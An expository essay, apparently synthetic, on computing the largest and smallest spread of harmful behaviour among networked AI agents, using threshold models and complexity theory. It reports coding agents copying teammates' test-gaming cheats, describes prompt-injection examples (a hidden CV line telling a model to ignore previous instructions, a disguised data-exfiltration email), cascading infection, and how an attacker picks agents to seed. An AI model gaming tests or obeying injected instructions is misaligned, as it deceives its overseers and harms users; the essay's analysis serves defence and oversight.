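# Upper and lower bounds on the spread of a harmful behaviour among AI agents

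## The question and the background it needs

An AI agent is a running AI model that acts on a task, for example by writing and executing code, editing files or sending messages. Agents often work in teams and read one another's output, so a harmful behaviour that starts with one agent can spread to the others. Sociologists have long studied how behaviour spreads by example. Computer scientists later asked how much computation it takes to predict the spread, and found that some predictions take far more than others.

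In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, solve the problem honestly and fail the test, or report the fault. Agents in teams also had a shared record, a file of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, usually labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. With the model Vaid used most, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 7% of agents working alone.

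Anyone who runs such a team will want to know the largest and smallest number of agents that could end up cheating, given who reads whose work and which agents have already cheated.

How far a behaviour spreads can depend on the order of events. Suppose five agents share a record. One has cheated, one has reported the faulty test, and three have yet to choose. Each of the three will follow whichever example it reads first. If all three read about the cheating first, four agents end up cheating. If they read the report first, only the original agent has cheated. The *largest spread* of cheating in this team is therefore four, and the *smallest spread* is one. Both numbers refer to final states, in which no further agent can adopt any behaviour.

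The largest spread is the most agents that can end up cheating, so an operator who can tolerate that many need not worry about timing. The smallest spread means that at least that many agents will cheat whatever the order of events. If it is 900 agents out of 1,000, rearranging the schedule cannot bring the number any lower, and the operator has to change the agents, the links between them or the starting point. One can list the possibilities by hand for five agents, but twenty undecided agents with two options each allow about a million combinations, and Vaid's largest networks had 256 agents.

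### How behaviours and instructions travel

Any context that agents share can carry a behaviour, and Vaid mentions code repositories, team records and common memory. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave six agents working on a coding project several channels at once: private messages, common files and a memory file for notes. The researchers planted an idea, and the drive to spread it, in the standing instructions of one agent, which could only send messages. Agents that took up the idea could write it into files and memory, where it remained after their working context was wiped. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, though some did spread. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that cheating elicited in one coding agent could pass to others, even from small open models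 to stronger closed ones.

An injected instruction spreads behaviour more directly than a copied cheat, which spreads by example. Somebody places text in material that an agent will read, hoping that the agent will obey it even though its user didn't ask for this. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model only predicts the next piece of text, and nothing in that process separates the material it should assess from the instructions it should follow. Attackers have since become subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an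 email that reads like a routine follow-up from a colleague and asks the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing.

An injected instruction may also order the agent that reads it to pass it on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading infection" for malicious instructions that spread through messages and handoffs between agents, as each recipient repeats them to the agents it deals with. For counting purposes, obeying such an instruction is a behaviour that an agent can adopt, like copying a cheat or reporting a fault.

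### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains why most of one group may take up a behaviour while a similar group hardly reacts. It gives each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. In a potential riot, a person with a threshold of 0 will break a window even if no one else has, while a person with a threshold of 80% will join only once 80% of the crowd has.

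Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, illustrate the idea with two crowds of ten, both with an average threshold of 4.5. In the first crowd, the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The member with threshold 0 acts at once, which is enough for the member with threshold 1 to join. Two are then enough for the next member, and this continues until all ten have joined. In the second crowd, five members have threshold 0 and five have threshold 9. The first five act immediately, but the other five never join because each needs nine members to be acting.

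Granovetter reduced the process to one equation. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or less. Everyone whose threshold the crowd has reached joins at the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at the point where F(r) = r. For the split crowd, F(0) is one half and F(½) is still one half, so the spread halts there. For the evenly spaced crowd, F stays a tenth ahead of r until nobody is left to join.

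In Granovetter's own example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and all of them end up rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the riot ends after one person breaks a window. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost the same. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds a crowd whose members are strongly inclined to act but do nothing because nobody will go first. Similarly, measuring how prone the average AI agent is to cheat is not enough to determine how far cheating will spread through a team, and an injected instruction may cause the first agent to cheat. An agent that shows a behaviour from the start, for whatever reason, is a *seed*.

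Some behaviours spread by *single-contact adoption*, in which one peer's example is enough, just as a person can catch a disease from one infected person. Other behaviours need several examples, and the number can differ between individuals. Granovetter gave the example of rumours, which some people repeat after one hearing and others believe only when a second or third person tells them. The number of examples needed affects which links in a network matter. Harris and Topaz explain that a long-range tie between two distant groups speeds up single-contact adoption but may do nothing for a behaviour that needs two examples, because the tie delivers only one. Language model agents deciding whether to accept a claim seem, at least partly, to need several examples. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) reports an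 S-shaped response to the number of peers endorsing the claim.

A headcount also treats all peers equally. If an agent trusts some peers more than others, each peer gets a *weight*, and the agent can adopt a behaviour only once the total weight of the peers already showing it reaches the threshold.

In Granovetter's model, people choose only between joining and staying out. Each person who joins can only make it easier for others to join, so a crowd with given thresholds reaches the same end point whatever the order of events, and its largest and smallest spread are equal. The five coding agents above have more than one end point because cheating competes with reporting the fault. An agent that settles on reporting the fault can no longer adopt the cheat, and its report may lead others to report it too, so the largest and smallest spread of the cheat differ.

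### Easy and hard calculations

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps never exceeds roughly N^k, where N is the size of the input and k is a fixed number. Checking a guest list for duplicates by comparing every pair of names takes polynomial time, with k equal to 2. A list of 100 names takes 4,950 comparisons, and a list of 200 takes 19,900. The class P contains the problems that some polynomial-time method solves.

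*NP* is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a large jigsaw puzzle with a misleading pattern. Assembling it may require a painstaking search through the pieces, but a glance at the finished picture is enough to confirm that it is right.

A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick (polynomial-time) method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. One of Mole's examples is deciding whether a subway network has a route that visits every station exactly once. A quick method that worked on any network could be adapted to decide whether a given map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring territories match, and to solve every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, so statements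 about NP-hard problems include the condition "unless P equals NP".

A question about a guarantee often has the opposite form: does something *never* happen? Suppose a host has 400 acquaintances, some of whom are feuding, and suspects that every party of 100 would include two enemies. A single guest list without enemies would disprove this, and anyone could check that list in minutes. Confirming the suspicion is harder, because there are about 10^96 possible lists and no general shortcut is known for ruling them all out. The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a short piece of evidence can establish the answer "no". The hardest of them, including the host's, are called *co-NP-complete*. A polynomial-time method for any co-NP-complete problem would again mean that P equals NP. "Will this agent end up cheating in every final state?" has the same form as the host's question,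 since one final state in which the agent stays honest makes the answer "no".

When an exact answer is too hard to compute, an estimate may be enough if we know how wrong it can be. The survey *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* defines the *approximation ratio* for this purpose. A method for a minimisation problem has ratio r if, on every input, it finds a solution whose value is at most r times the true minimum. Finding a courier's shortest round trip is NP-hard, but on ordinary maps there is a polynomial-time method with ratio 3/2. If the shortest trip is 40 kilometres, the method returns one of at most 60. For some other problems, even achieving a small ratio is NP-hard.

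All these labels describe the worst case. Mole cites a proof that certain questions about Tetris are hard even to approximate, and observes that the proof does not show whether they are hard for the random sequences of blocks that players actually meet, because whoever writes such a proof designs the sequences to be hard. Similarly, a hardness theorem about networks of agents rules out a quick method that works on every network, but a particular team of agents may still be easy to analyse.

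### A theorem about products

The central result comes from *Social Networks with Competing Products* (Apt and Markakis, 2012), which studies people who choose among several alternatives under the influence of their friends, as when mobile phone users prefer the provider their friends use. The work first appeared as a conference paper in 2011, and a journal version followed in 2014. The journal version lets a person's threshold differ from one product to another, which the conference paper did not. In terms of agents and behaviours, if the network, the thresholds and the seeds are known, one can compute the largest spread of a behaviour among n agents in a number of steps proportional to n². With three or more behaviours, the smallest spread is NP-hard to compute, and also NP-hard to approximate within any ratio that grows more slowly than n.

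Apt and Markakis discuss the theorem from the standpoint of a company selling a product, which wants wide adoption. When the behaviour is harmful, the largest possible spread, which is easy to compute, becomes the worst case, and the smallest, which is hard to compute, becomes the best case.

The proofs do not depend on the alternatives being products, but applying them to AI agents is still an argument by analogy, and it is only as good as the resemblance between agents and the customers in the model. Those customers respond to the combined weight of their friends' choices, pick at most one product, and never reverse a decision. The calculation also requires knowing the whole network and everyone's starting position. Some of these assumptions seem doubtful for coding agents. For example, an agent can discard its submission and write another in the next round, whereas a customer who has signed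 a phone contract usually has to keep to it for a while.

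## The model: agents choosing among several behaviours

Apt and Markakis start from a map of who influences whom. For AI agents, an arrow runs from agent j to agent i whenever i reads j's work. The arrows need a direction because a reviewer may read a programmer's code without the programmer reading the reviewer's notes. The agents whose work i reads are its *in-neighbours*. Each arrow has a weight w(j, i) between 0 and 1, and the weights of the arrows into any one agent add up to at most 1. In the networks of 256 agents that Vaid built, each agent saw the code of six others. If all six count equally, each has a weight of 1/6.

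Every agent also has a *menu*, the set of behaviours open to it, and menus can differ between agents. Apt and Markakis were thinking of products that some customers cannot afford or cannot buy where they live. Among AI agents, the differences could come from tools, instructions or training. Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so one might reasonably leave cheating off that agent's menu.

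An agent has adopted a behaviour when that behaviour is the only one on its menu. A seed is an agent whose menu has only one behaviour from the start. In each network, Vaid planted one seed for cheating, which cheated in every round, and 64 seeds for honest work, which always submitted correct code.

Finally, each agent i has a threshold θ(i, t), greater than 0 and at most 1, for each behaviour t on its menu. Apt and Markakis interpret it as the agent's resistance to that behaviour. An agent with six equally weighted in-neighbours might copy a cheat after one of them has used it (a threshold of 1/6) but report a fault only after three of them have done so (a threshold of 1/2).

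### The adoption rule

An agent i with two or more behaviours left on its menu can adopt one of them, t, if

Σ w(j, i) ≥ θ(i, t),

where the sum runs over the in-neighbours j that have already adopted t. Reaching the threshold exactly is enough. Once the agent adopts t, everything else disappears from its menu for good.

Agents without in-neighbours can adopt any behaviour on their menus at any time. All other agents need an example before they can adopt a behaviour, because no threshold is zero. Granovetter's first rioter, who breaks a window when nobody else has, must therefore be either a seed or an agent without in-neighbours in this model. A behaviour that no such agent starts will never appear, because its first adopter would have had nobody to copy.

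The rule determines which behaviours an agent can adopt, but not when it acts or which behaviour it chooses if several have reached their thresholds. The agent need not choose the behaviour with the most support. For example, if cheating has support 1/2, reporting has support 1/3 and both thresholds are 1/3, the agent can adopt either.

Several agents may adopt at the same moment, but this adds no new outcomes. They could have adopted one at a time with the same result, because the examples each relied on would still be there. Each agent adopts at most once, so a network of n agents reaches a final state after at most n adoptions. Some agents may still be undecided in that state, with two or more behaviours on their menus and too little support for any of them.

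Nothing in this process is random. The model extends the linear threshold model, which has a single behaviour and which Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos used in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* to work out which customers a marketer should win over first. In their version, the weights obey the same limit, but each person's threshold is a random number between 0 and 1 because the marketer doesn't know it. Once the thresholds and the seeds are fixed, only one outcome is possible, as in Granovetter's crowds. Apt and Markakis treat the thresholds as known, and different outcomes arise from the timing and the choices of the agents. The final states therefore have no probabilities, and one that requires a very unusual sequence of events counts as much towards the largest and smallest spread as one that would happen often.

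### Six agents

A small network shows how much can depend on a choice between two harmless behaviours. Let h be cheating, r reporting the fault and w honest work. All thresholds are 1/2.

| Agent | Menu | Whose work it reads |
|---|---|---|
| H | h | nobody's (a seed for cheating) |
| X | r, w | nobody's |
| A | r, h | X and H, with weight 1/2 each |
| B | w, h | X and H, with weight 1/2 each |
| C | w, h | A and B, with weight 1/2 each |
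| D | w, h | C, with weight 1 |

Each of these agents needs only one example to adopt a behaviour on its menu. Each agent's threshold is the same for every behaviour, so the network also fits the more restricted model that Apt and Markakis (2011) presented first, in *Diffusion in Social Networks with Competing Products*.

Suppose X settles on honest work. A can't copy X, because A can only report or cheat. Nobody A reads has reported anything, so A copies H and cheats. B can copy either X's honest work or H's cheating. If B works honestly, C can copy either B's honest work or A's cheating, and D does whatever C did. Only H and A cheat if C works honestly, but four agents cheat if C copies A. If B cheats instead, C reads only cheaters, so everyone except X ends up cheating.

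Suppose X reports the fault instead. A can follow X and report too, but B can't, because reporting is not on its menu. The only other agent B reads is H, so B has to cheat. C can't report either, and nobody it reads is working honestly, so it has to cheat, and D follows. If A reports, the total falls from five to four, but B, C and D still cheat.

That gives five final states:

| X | A | B | C | D | Agents cheating, including H |
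|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | h | w | w | w | 2 |
| w | h | w | h | h | 4 |
| w | h | h | h | h | 5 |
| r | r | h | h | h | 4 |
| r | h | h | h | h | 5 |

The smallest spread of cheating is two agents and the largest is five, but no order of events leads to exactly three. X never cheats, and both of its options look like good conduct, but if it reports the fault, B, C and D must all cheat.

Timing alone can determine which behaviour C adopts. If B has settled on honest work while A is still undecided, C can adopt only honest work at that moment. If A has cheated while B is still undecided, C can only cheat. Once both have acted, C can choose either behaviour, unless it has already settled on one.

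Small changes to the menus can also change the smallest spread. Suppose B could also report. If X reports, A and B can both follow it, and then C has nobody to copy, because neither A nor B is cheating or working honestly. C and D stay undecided forever, and H remains the only cheater, so the smallest spread falls from two to one. Adding reporting to D's menu would change nothing, because D reads only C, which can't report, so D could never reach the threshold for reporting.

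The idea of an undecided agent makes sense for customers, who may not buy a phone at all. It fits less well for a coding agent that has to submit something by the end of the round. Simon and Apt (2012), in *Social Network Games*, draw this distinction for people, who can decide against a holiday but, as parents, have to pick a secondary school for their child. When counting cheaters, an undecided agent counts as one that has not cheated.

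### How rivals get in the way

An agent's support for cheating can rise but never fall, because the peers that supply it cannot switch behaviours. A rival behaviour can therefore stop the agent from cheating only if the agent adopts the rival before cheating, or if enough of its in-neighbours do. The weight of those in-neighbours then never counts towards the agent's support for cheating.

Suppose an agent reads ten others, each with a weight of 1/10, and has a threshold of 3/10 for cheating. Three of the ten have cheated and seven have reported the fault. The agent can still cheat. The seven reports may give it the option of reporting, but they do not cancel any of the three examples of cheating.

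*Scheduling a Cascade with Opposing Influences* (Hajiaghayi, Mahini and Sawant, 2013) models a planner who introduces an idea to one area after another. Each area compares how many earlier areas accepted the idea with how many rejected it. If the difference is at least as large as the area's threshold, the area follows the majority. Otherwise it follows its own initial preference. For example, an area with a threshold of three rejects the idea after three acceptances and seven rejections, because rejections lead by four. If AI agents weigh examples against each other in this way, a few honest agents could undo a cheater's influence even after the cheating has happened.

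Support for one behaviour also never counts towards another. Suppose an agent has four equally weighted in-neighbours and a threshold of 1/2 for every behaviour. Two of the four cheat, one reports the fault and one works honestly. Cheating is the only behaviour the agent can adopt, because the two neighbours who don't cheat are split between two alternatives, each with a support of only 1/4.

The same split raises the smallest spread among the six agents from one to two. If reporting and honest work were a single behaviour, "not cheating", both A and B could follow X's example. All of the undecided agents could then avoid cheating.

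Whether examples of different behaviours can add up depends on the behaviours. *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) models actions as points on a numerical scale, like ratings, and each agent's private opinion drifts towards the weighted average of the actions it observes. Suppose the available actions are −1, 0 and 1. An agent that gives equal weight to a peer at −1 and a peer at 1 observes an average of 0, and it can settle on 0 even though neither peer chose it. That could not happen in the model of Apt and Markakis, where somebody has to show a behaviour before an agent with in-neighbours can adopt it. Averaging seems sensible for ratings, but it's hard to see what the average of cheating and reporting a fault would be.

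### Permanent choices and free order

If agents' choices are not permanent, a network may never reach a final state. Simon and Apt keep the same networks but let agents switch to a more attractive behaviour or drop one without replacing it. An agent's payoff from a behaviour is the support for it minus the threshold, and the payoff from having no behaviour is zero.

Their example has three agents in a ring, P, Q and R, and three behaviours, numbered 1 to 3. P can choose 1 or 2, Q can choose 1 or 3, and R can choose 2 or 3. P reads R, Q reads P, and R reads Q. Each also reads a seed, which shows 1 to P, 3 to Q and 2 to R. All the thresholds are low enough for one example to make a behaviour worthwhile, but each agent gives more weight to the agent it reads than to the seed.

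P and Q start on 1, and R starts on 3. R can't match Q, so it falls back on its seed and moves to 2. P can now match R, so it moves to 2 as well. Q then has no example of 1 and moves to 3. R matches Q by moving to 3, P loses its example of 2 and returns to 1, and Q follows P back to 1. After these six switches the agents are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. No combination of choices satisfies all three. If choices were permanent, the process would end after at most three adoptions.

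Apt and Markakis point out that their model can't describe customers who leave an old product for a new one, because choices in it are permanent. If everybody has already chosen, a new alternative changes nothing. Likewise, a correction that reaches a team of agents after all of them have chosen has no effect in the model, even if it would have one in practice. Allowing agents to switch would take more than adding a rule, because an agent that switches may remove the support that another agent's choice depended on, and then that choice needs reconsidering too.

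In this literature, permanent choices are more common than letting agents decide in any order. He, Song and colleagues (2011), in *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model*, study a rumour and a correction that compete for the same people. As in the model of Apt and Markakis, the two sides accumulate support separately and nobody changes sides. But everyone decides in synchronised rounds, and a person who reaches both thresholds in the same round believes the rumour. He, Song and colleagues justify this rule by citing the finding in social psychology that negative information tends to prevail over positive information.

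Their rule gives a single answer for the six agents if X has chosen honest work at the start. In the first round, A cheats because it has no alternative, and B, which has an example of each behaviour, cheats because ties go to the harmful side. C cheats in the second round and D in the third, bringing the number of cheating agents to five. If ties went to honest work instead, B would work honestly in the first round, followed by C in the second and D in the third, and only two agents would cheat. The simulation's single answer therefore depends on the convention for ties, which here moves the result from the largest spread to the smallest. Apt and Markakis avoid such conventions by considering every order and every choice, and they have a quick test for whether a network has only one final state.

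### Five assumptions

Applying the model to AI agents means accepting five assumptions about them.

1. Peers influence an agent through thresholds. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, observe that threshold models have had to assume how people respond to their contacts, whereas researchers can measure the response of an AI agent by repeating a prompt with different numbers in it. The model does have room for some variation. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that an agent's threshold for believing a claim shifts with the plausibility of the claim, the reliability of the source and the agent's disposition, and one can represent such differences through the thresholds and weights as long as they stay fixed while the behaviour spreads.

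2. Adoption is final. Harris and Topaz make the same assumption in their model of institutional harm, where a person who has become active never reverts.

3. At least three behaviours compete, and examples of one never count towards another. The six agents illustrate both halves of this: reporting and honest work each keep some agent from cheating, but neither helps the other to spread.

4. Nobody controls the order of events. An operator who could dictate both the timing and the choice an agent makes when several behaviours are open to it could steer the team towards the smallest spread. One who can dictate neither has to reckon with every final state. Real operators may be somewhere in between, since they often decide which agent runs when but not what it does.

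5. The network and the seeds are known. This includes every link and its weight, every menu, every threshold, and which agents have already adopted what. A single mistake can be costly. If X turned out to have reported the fault before anyone checked, the smallest spread among the six agents would be four, not two.

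## The largest possible spread and why it is easy to compute

Since rival behaviours can keep agents from cheating only if they get in first, the most cheating happens when every agent puts off the rivals until nobody else can cheat. Apt and Markakis turn this observation into a method for computing the largest spread:

1. Start with the set of agents that already cheat. Add every agent that reads nobody's work and has cheating on its menu.
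2. Look for an undecided agent outside the set that has cheating on its menu and whose in-neighbours inside the set have a total weight of at least its threshold for cheating. Add it.
3. Repeat step 2 until no such agent is left, then count the set.

We call the resulting set M. To prove that its size is the largest spread, we need to show that all agents in M can cheat in a single final state, and that no agent outside M ever cheats.

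For the first part, let the agents in M cheat in the order in which the method added them. Each has the support it needs when its turn comes. After that no other agent can cheat, and this remains true as the remaining agents adopt rivals, because adopting a rival never adds to anyone's support for cheating. When nobody can move, the cheaters are exactly the members of M.

The second part is an induction on the order of adoption. Take any sequence of events and list the cheaters in the order in which they cheated. Suppose some of them are outside M, and let i be the earliest of these. Agent i isn't a seed and reads at least one other agent, because step 1 would otherwise have put it into M. So i cheated because the in-neighbours that had cheated before it had enough weight. Those in-neighbours all belong to M, since i is the first cheater outside it. The members of M therefore give i enough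 support by themselves, and the method would have added i before stopping. This contradicts the assumption that i is outside M, so every cheater belongs to M.

Every agent that cheats in any final state therefore belongs to M, and the same calculation shows whether a particular agent could ever cheat. The order in which the method adds agents doesn't matter, because a single behaviour spreading alone can end in only one state.

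In the six-agent network, the method starts with H alone because X, which reads nobody, cannot cheat. H gives A and B a support of 1/2 each, which meets their thresholds. C then has a support of 1, and D follows C. The resulting set is H, A, B, C and D, and its size of five matches the largest spread in the full list of final states.

### The running time

To carry out step 2 quickly, the method keeps a counter for each agent, showing the total weight of its in-neighbours that have joined the set. When an agent joins, the method adds the appropriate weight to the counter of each agent that reads it. Any undecided agent whose counter reaches its threshold joins next, provided that cheating is on its menu.

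The method follows each arrow at most once, with a fixed amount of work each time. A network of n agents has at most n(n − 1) arrows, so the number of steps is at most a constant times n², written O(n²). The six-agent example takes five additions because the method doesn't use the two arrows that leave X.

Apt and Markakis warn that even n² steps may be too many for a huge network. Most of those steps are unnecessary if each agent reads only a few others and the operator already has a list of who reads whom. Vaid's networks of 256 agents, with six in-neighbours each, have 1,536 of the 65,280 possible arrows. For a million agents reading six others each, the computation would take at most six million additions.

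The calculation also needs less information than the full model, because it doesn't use the number of rival behaviours or the thresholds for adopting them. An operator who is unsure of a threshold for cheating can use the lowest plausible value. This can only enlarge M, so the answer is still a valid upper bound. Anyone can check the answer without repeating the calculation by confirming that each undecided agent outside M either cannot cheat or gets too little support from M.

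### Warnings and discouraging examples

In the model, a report of a fault never cancels an example of cheating. Suppose that it does, and that agent i can cheat only if

Σ w(j, i) − Σ v(j, i) ≥ θ(i, h),

where the first sum runs over the in-neighbours that have cheated, the second runs over those that have issued a warning, and v(j, i) is the weight that i gives to a warning from j.

In the worst order of events, nobody issues a new warning until the cheating has stopped spreading. Later warnings can't undo the cheating, so only the warnings present at the start affect the result. The method adds their weight to each agent's threshold and otherwise runs as before. The answer is still exact, because under any other order an agent faces at least those initial warnings and so needs at least as much support to cheat.

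Suppose that in the six-agent network each report cancels one example of cheating. If X has reported the fault at the start, A and B each read one example of cheating and one report, so their net support is zero and H remains the only cheater. If X hasn't chosen yet, A and B may read H's work first, and the largest spread is still five. A monitor that posts a warning only after it notices cheating may be very useful in practice, but it doesn't lower this bound unless the operator can make the other agents read the warning before they act.

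Seeing others cheat may also discourage agents from cheating. In *Dynamical influence processes on networks* (2013), each agent has an on-threshold and an off-threshold, and is active only when the share of active neighbours lies between the two. The model is meant to capture fashions, which people imitate until too many others have joined in. One of its example agents has thresholds of 33% and 85%. A coding agent might copy a trick that two of its six teammates have used, but become suspicious if all six have submitted it.

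The proof breaks down for such an agent. It relied on the fact that if some of M's members give an agent enough support, all of them together do too. To restore this, let f(S) be the agent's response when S is the set of its in-neighbours that have cheated, and suppose it can cheat if f(S) ≥ θ. Replace f with its running maximum,

f*(S) = the largest value of f(T) over all subsets T of S.

The running maximum never falls as more agents cheat, and is never smaller than f. Any agent that can cheat under the original response can therefore cheat under the new one, and the earlier induction shows that the enlarged set contains every possible cheater. For the agent with two thresholds, taking the running maximum means ignoring the off-threshold. If an agent's response depends only on the number of cheating in-neighbours, one can read the running maximum from a short table.

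The result is an upper bound but may no longer be exact. Suppose E is a seed for cheating, G copies E, and K will cheat only if G has cheated and E has not. K never cheats, because G cheats only after E does. The running maximum still counts K, because G's example alone would be enough to make K cheat, so the bound is three even though only two agents cheat.

Harris and Topaz consider a case in which the running maximum is especially simple. One agent's misconduct may trigger oversight that makes its peers more careful, so that its net influence on them is negative. If all influences add up, taking the running maximum amounts to setting the negative influences to zero.

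### More than one way to cheat

A coding agent might cheat by returning the wrong answer that a faulty test expects, or by deleting the test. If the operator cares only about the total number of cheaters, and an example of either trick counts fully towards adopting the other, the operator can treat the two as a single behaviour. If each trick needs its own examples, the largest total is much harder to find.

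Apt and Markakis proved that, even with only two behaviours, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a final state in which every agent has adopted one of them. If both are forms of cheating, the question becomes whether every agent can end up cheating, and computing the largest total would answer it.

The proof starts from PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. In an example with the numbers 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, which total 32, each number gets an agent that reads no other agent and can cheat in either of two ways. Two more agents, Y and Z, read all five of these agents. Y also reads a seed for the first kind of cheating, and Z reads one for the second.

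Y and Z each give the five agents weights equal to their numbers divided by 64. Each gives its seed a weight of 32/64 and has a threshold of 48/64. Y can only cheat in the first way, because the five agents without the seed supply at most 32/64. Besides its seed, Y needs 16/64 from agents that have chosen the first way, while Z needs 16/64 from agents that have chosen the second. The five agents have a total weight of 32/64, so Y and Z can both cheat only if the numbers split evenly. These numbers do, since 6 and 10 add up to 16, as do 3, 5 and 8, so all nine agents can cheat. If the numbers had no even split, one of Y and Z would always stay undecided.

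It is easy to check by hand every way of splitting five numbers into two groups, but a list of 100 has about 6 × 10^29 splits. PARTITION is NP-complete, so a quick method for finding the largest total in every network would mean that P equals NP.

There is still a quick upper bound. Suppose cheating comes in m variants, and let M₁, …, Mₘ be the sets that the method produces when it lets one variant spread at a time. The number of agents that belong to at least one of these sets is a valid bound, and it is at most m times too high:

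- In any final state, the agents showing variant v all belong to Mᵥ, so the total number of cheaters is at most the size of the union.
- The union is at most m times as large as the largest of the sets.
- Some final state has every member of that largest set cheating, so the true maximum is at least as large as that set.

In the nine-agent network, each variant alone can reach seven agents, and the union contains all nine. Nine is the exact maximum when the numbers split evenly and one too many when they don't. The union can overestimate the maximum by much more. Suppose an agent that reads nobody can cheat in either of two ways. Two hundred other agents read only that agent, and half of them can copy only the first way while the other half can copy only the second. At most 101 agents can end up cheating, but the union contains 201.

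### An attacker who chooses the seeds

Someone who injects instructions may be able to choose which k agents to compromise. The method quickly computes the largest spread for any particular choice, but there may be too many choices to try. A network of 256 agents has about 2.8 million sets of three agents, which a computer can work through, but about 3 × 10^17 sets of ten, which is too many.

Kempe and colleagues proved that, with fixed thresholds, the most damaging set is NP-hard to approximate even within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε above zero. An approximation that loose would be nearly worthless, because the spread can't exceed n, the number of agents.

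The proof uses a problem called Set Cover. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether some k of the available translators speak all 20 languages needed at a conference. The proof represents each translator and each language by an agent. Each language agent reads the agents for the translators who speak that language, and cheats as soon as one of them does. A very large number N of additional agents read all the language agents and cheat only if all 20 have cheated.

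If k translators cover every language, an attacker who seeds them makes all 20 language agents cheat, and the N other agents then cheat too. If no k translators cover every language, at least one language agent never cheats, and fewer than 20 + k agents cheat in total. The attacker does no better by seeding other kinds of agent. N can be made so large that even a crude estimate of the worst case would show whether k translators can cover every language.

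The largest expected spread is easier to approximate if thresholds are random. Kempe and colleagues analysed a greedy method that picks seeds one at a time, always adding the agent that increases the expected spread the most. When each threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this method achieves at least about 63% of the highest possible expected spread. If the greedy seeds lead to 100 cheaters on average, no other set of the same size can lead to more than about 160 on average. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns: a new seed must add less when there are already many others. Fixed thresholds can violate this condition, as in the translator example, where the seed that covers the last language brings in N agents at once.

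Returns also diminish under single-contact adoption, even with fixed thresholds, because each seed reaches everyone downstream of it, and these groups may overlap. The 63% guarantee therefore applies there too. However, *How to Influence People with Partial Incentives* (2014) proves that finding the exact worst set is still NP-hard when every weight and every threshold is 1/2, a case where one adopting contact is enough.

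An attacker might instead want to know how few seeds are needed to spread the behaviour to most of the network. Kempe and colleagues cite a proof by Chen that, with fixed thresholds, this number is hard to approximate even within a factor of any fixed power of log n. According to *Some Results on the Target Set Selection Problem* (2011), Chen also showed that finding the smallest set of seeds that spreads the behaviour to every agent is NP-hard even when no agent needs more than two examples to adopt it.

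The worst case remains hard to approximate even when the attacker has only a few seeds. Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues (2013) showed, assuming a standard conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, that no method can approximate it well if its running time grows only moderately with the size of the network, even if that time may grow very fast with the number of seeds, k.

Researchers who test AI agents therefore tend to place seeds by a rule of thumb. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses networks of 18 to 42 agents and makes the agent with the most followers the persuader. Some runs add a second persuader relatively far from the first. These choices are sensible for a reproducible experiment, but they don't reveal the worst case. If agents need two examples before they adopt a behaviour, it may not spread at all from two distant seeds, even when two neighbouring seeds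 would start a cascade. In experiments on networks of scientific collaborators, Kempe and colleagues found that their greedy method did significantly better than picking the best-connected people.

### When no k seeds can spread anything

Although the size of the worst cascade is hard to estimate, Harris and Topaz found a simple way to tell whether there can be a cascade at all. For each agent i, let Tₖ(i) be the sum of the k largest weights on the arrows into i. If no agent cheats without an example, then no set of up to k seeds can make anyone else cheat if and only if

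Tₖ(i) < θ(i, h) for every agent i that could cheat.

If the condition holds, any k seeds together give each agent less support than it needs. No other agent cheats in the first step, so the second step starts from the same state and the cheating never spreads. If the condition fails for some agent i, the attacker can seed the k in-neighbours with the largest weights, and i can cheat. Checking the condition means finding the k largest weights for each agent, which is quick even when the number of possible seed sets is very large.

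Suppose every agent in a network of 256 reads six others with a weight of 1/6 each and has a threshold of 1/2 for cheating. Two seeds supply any agent with a weight of at most 1/3, so no two seeds can spread the cheating, but three can supply 1/2, which meets the threshold. If one agent instead gives a weight of 1/2 to a lead programmer and 1/10 to each of five others, seeding the lead alone can make that agent cheat, and the network no longer passes the test for k = 1.

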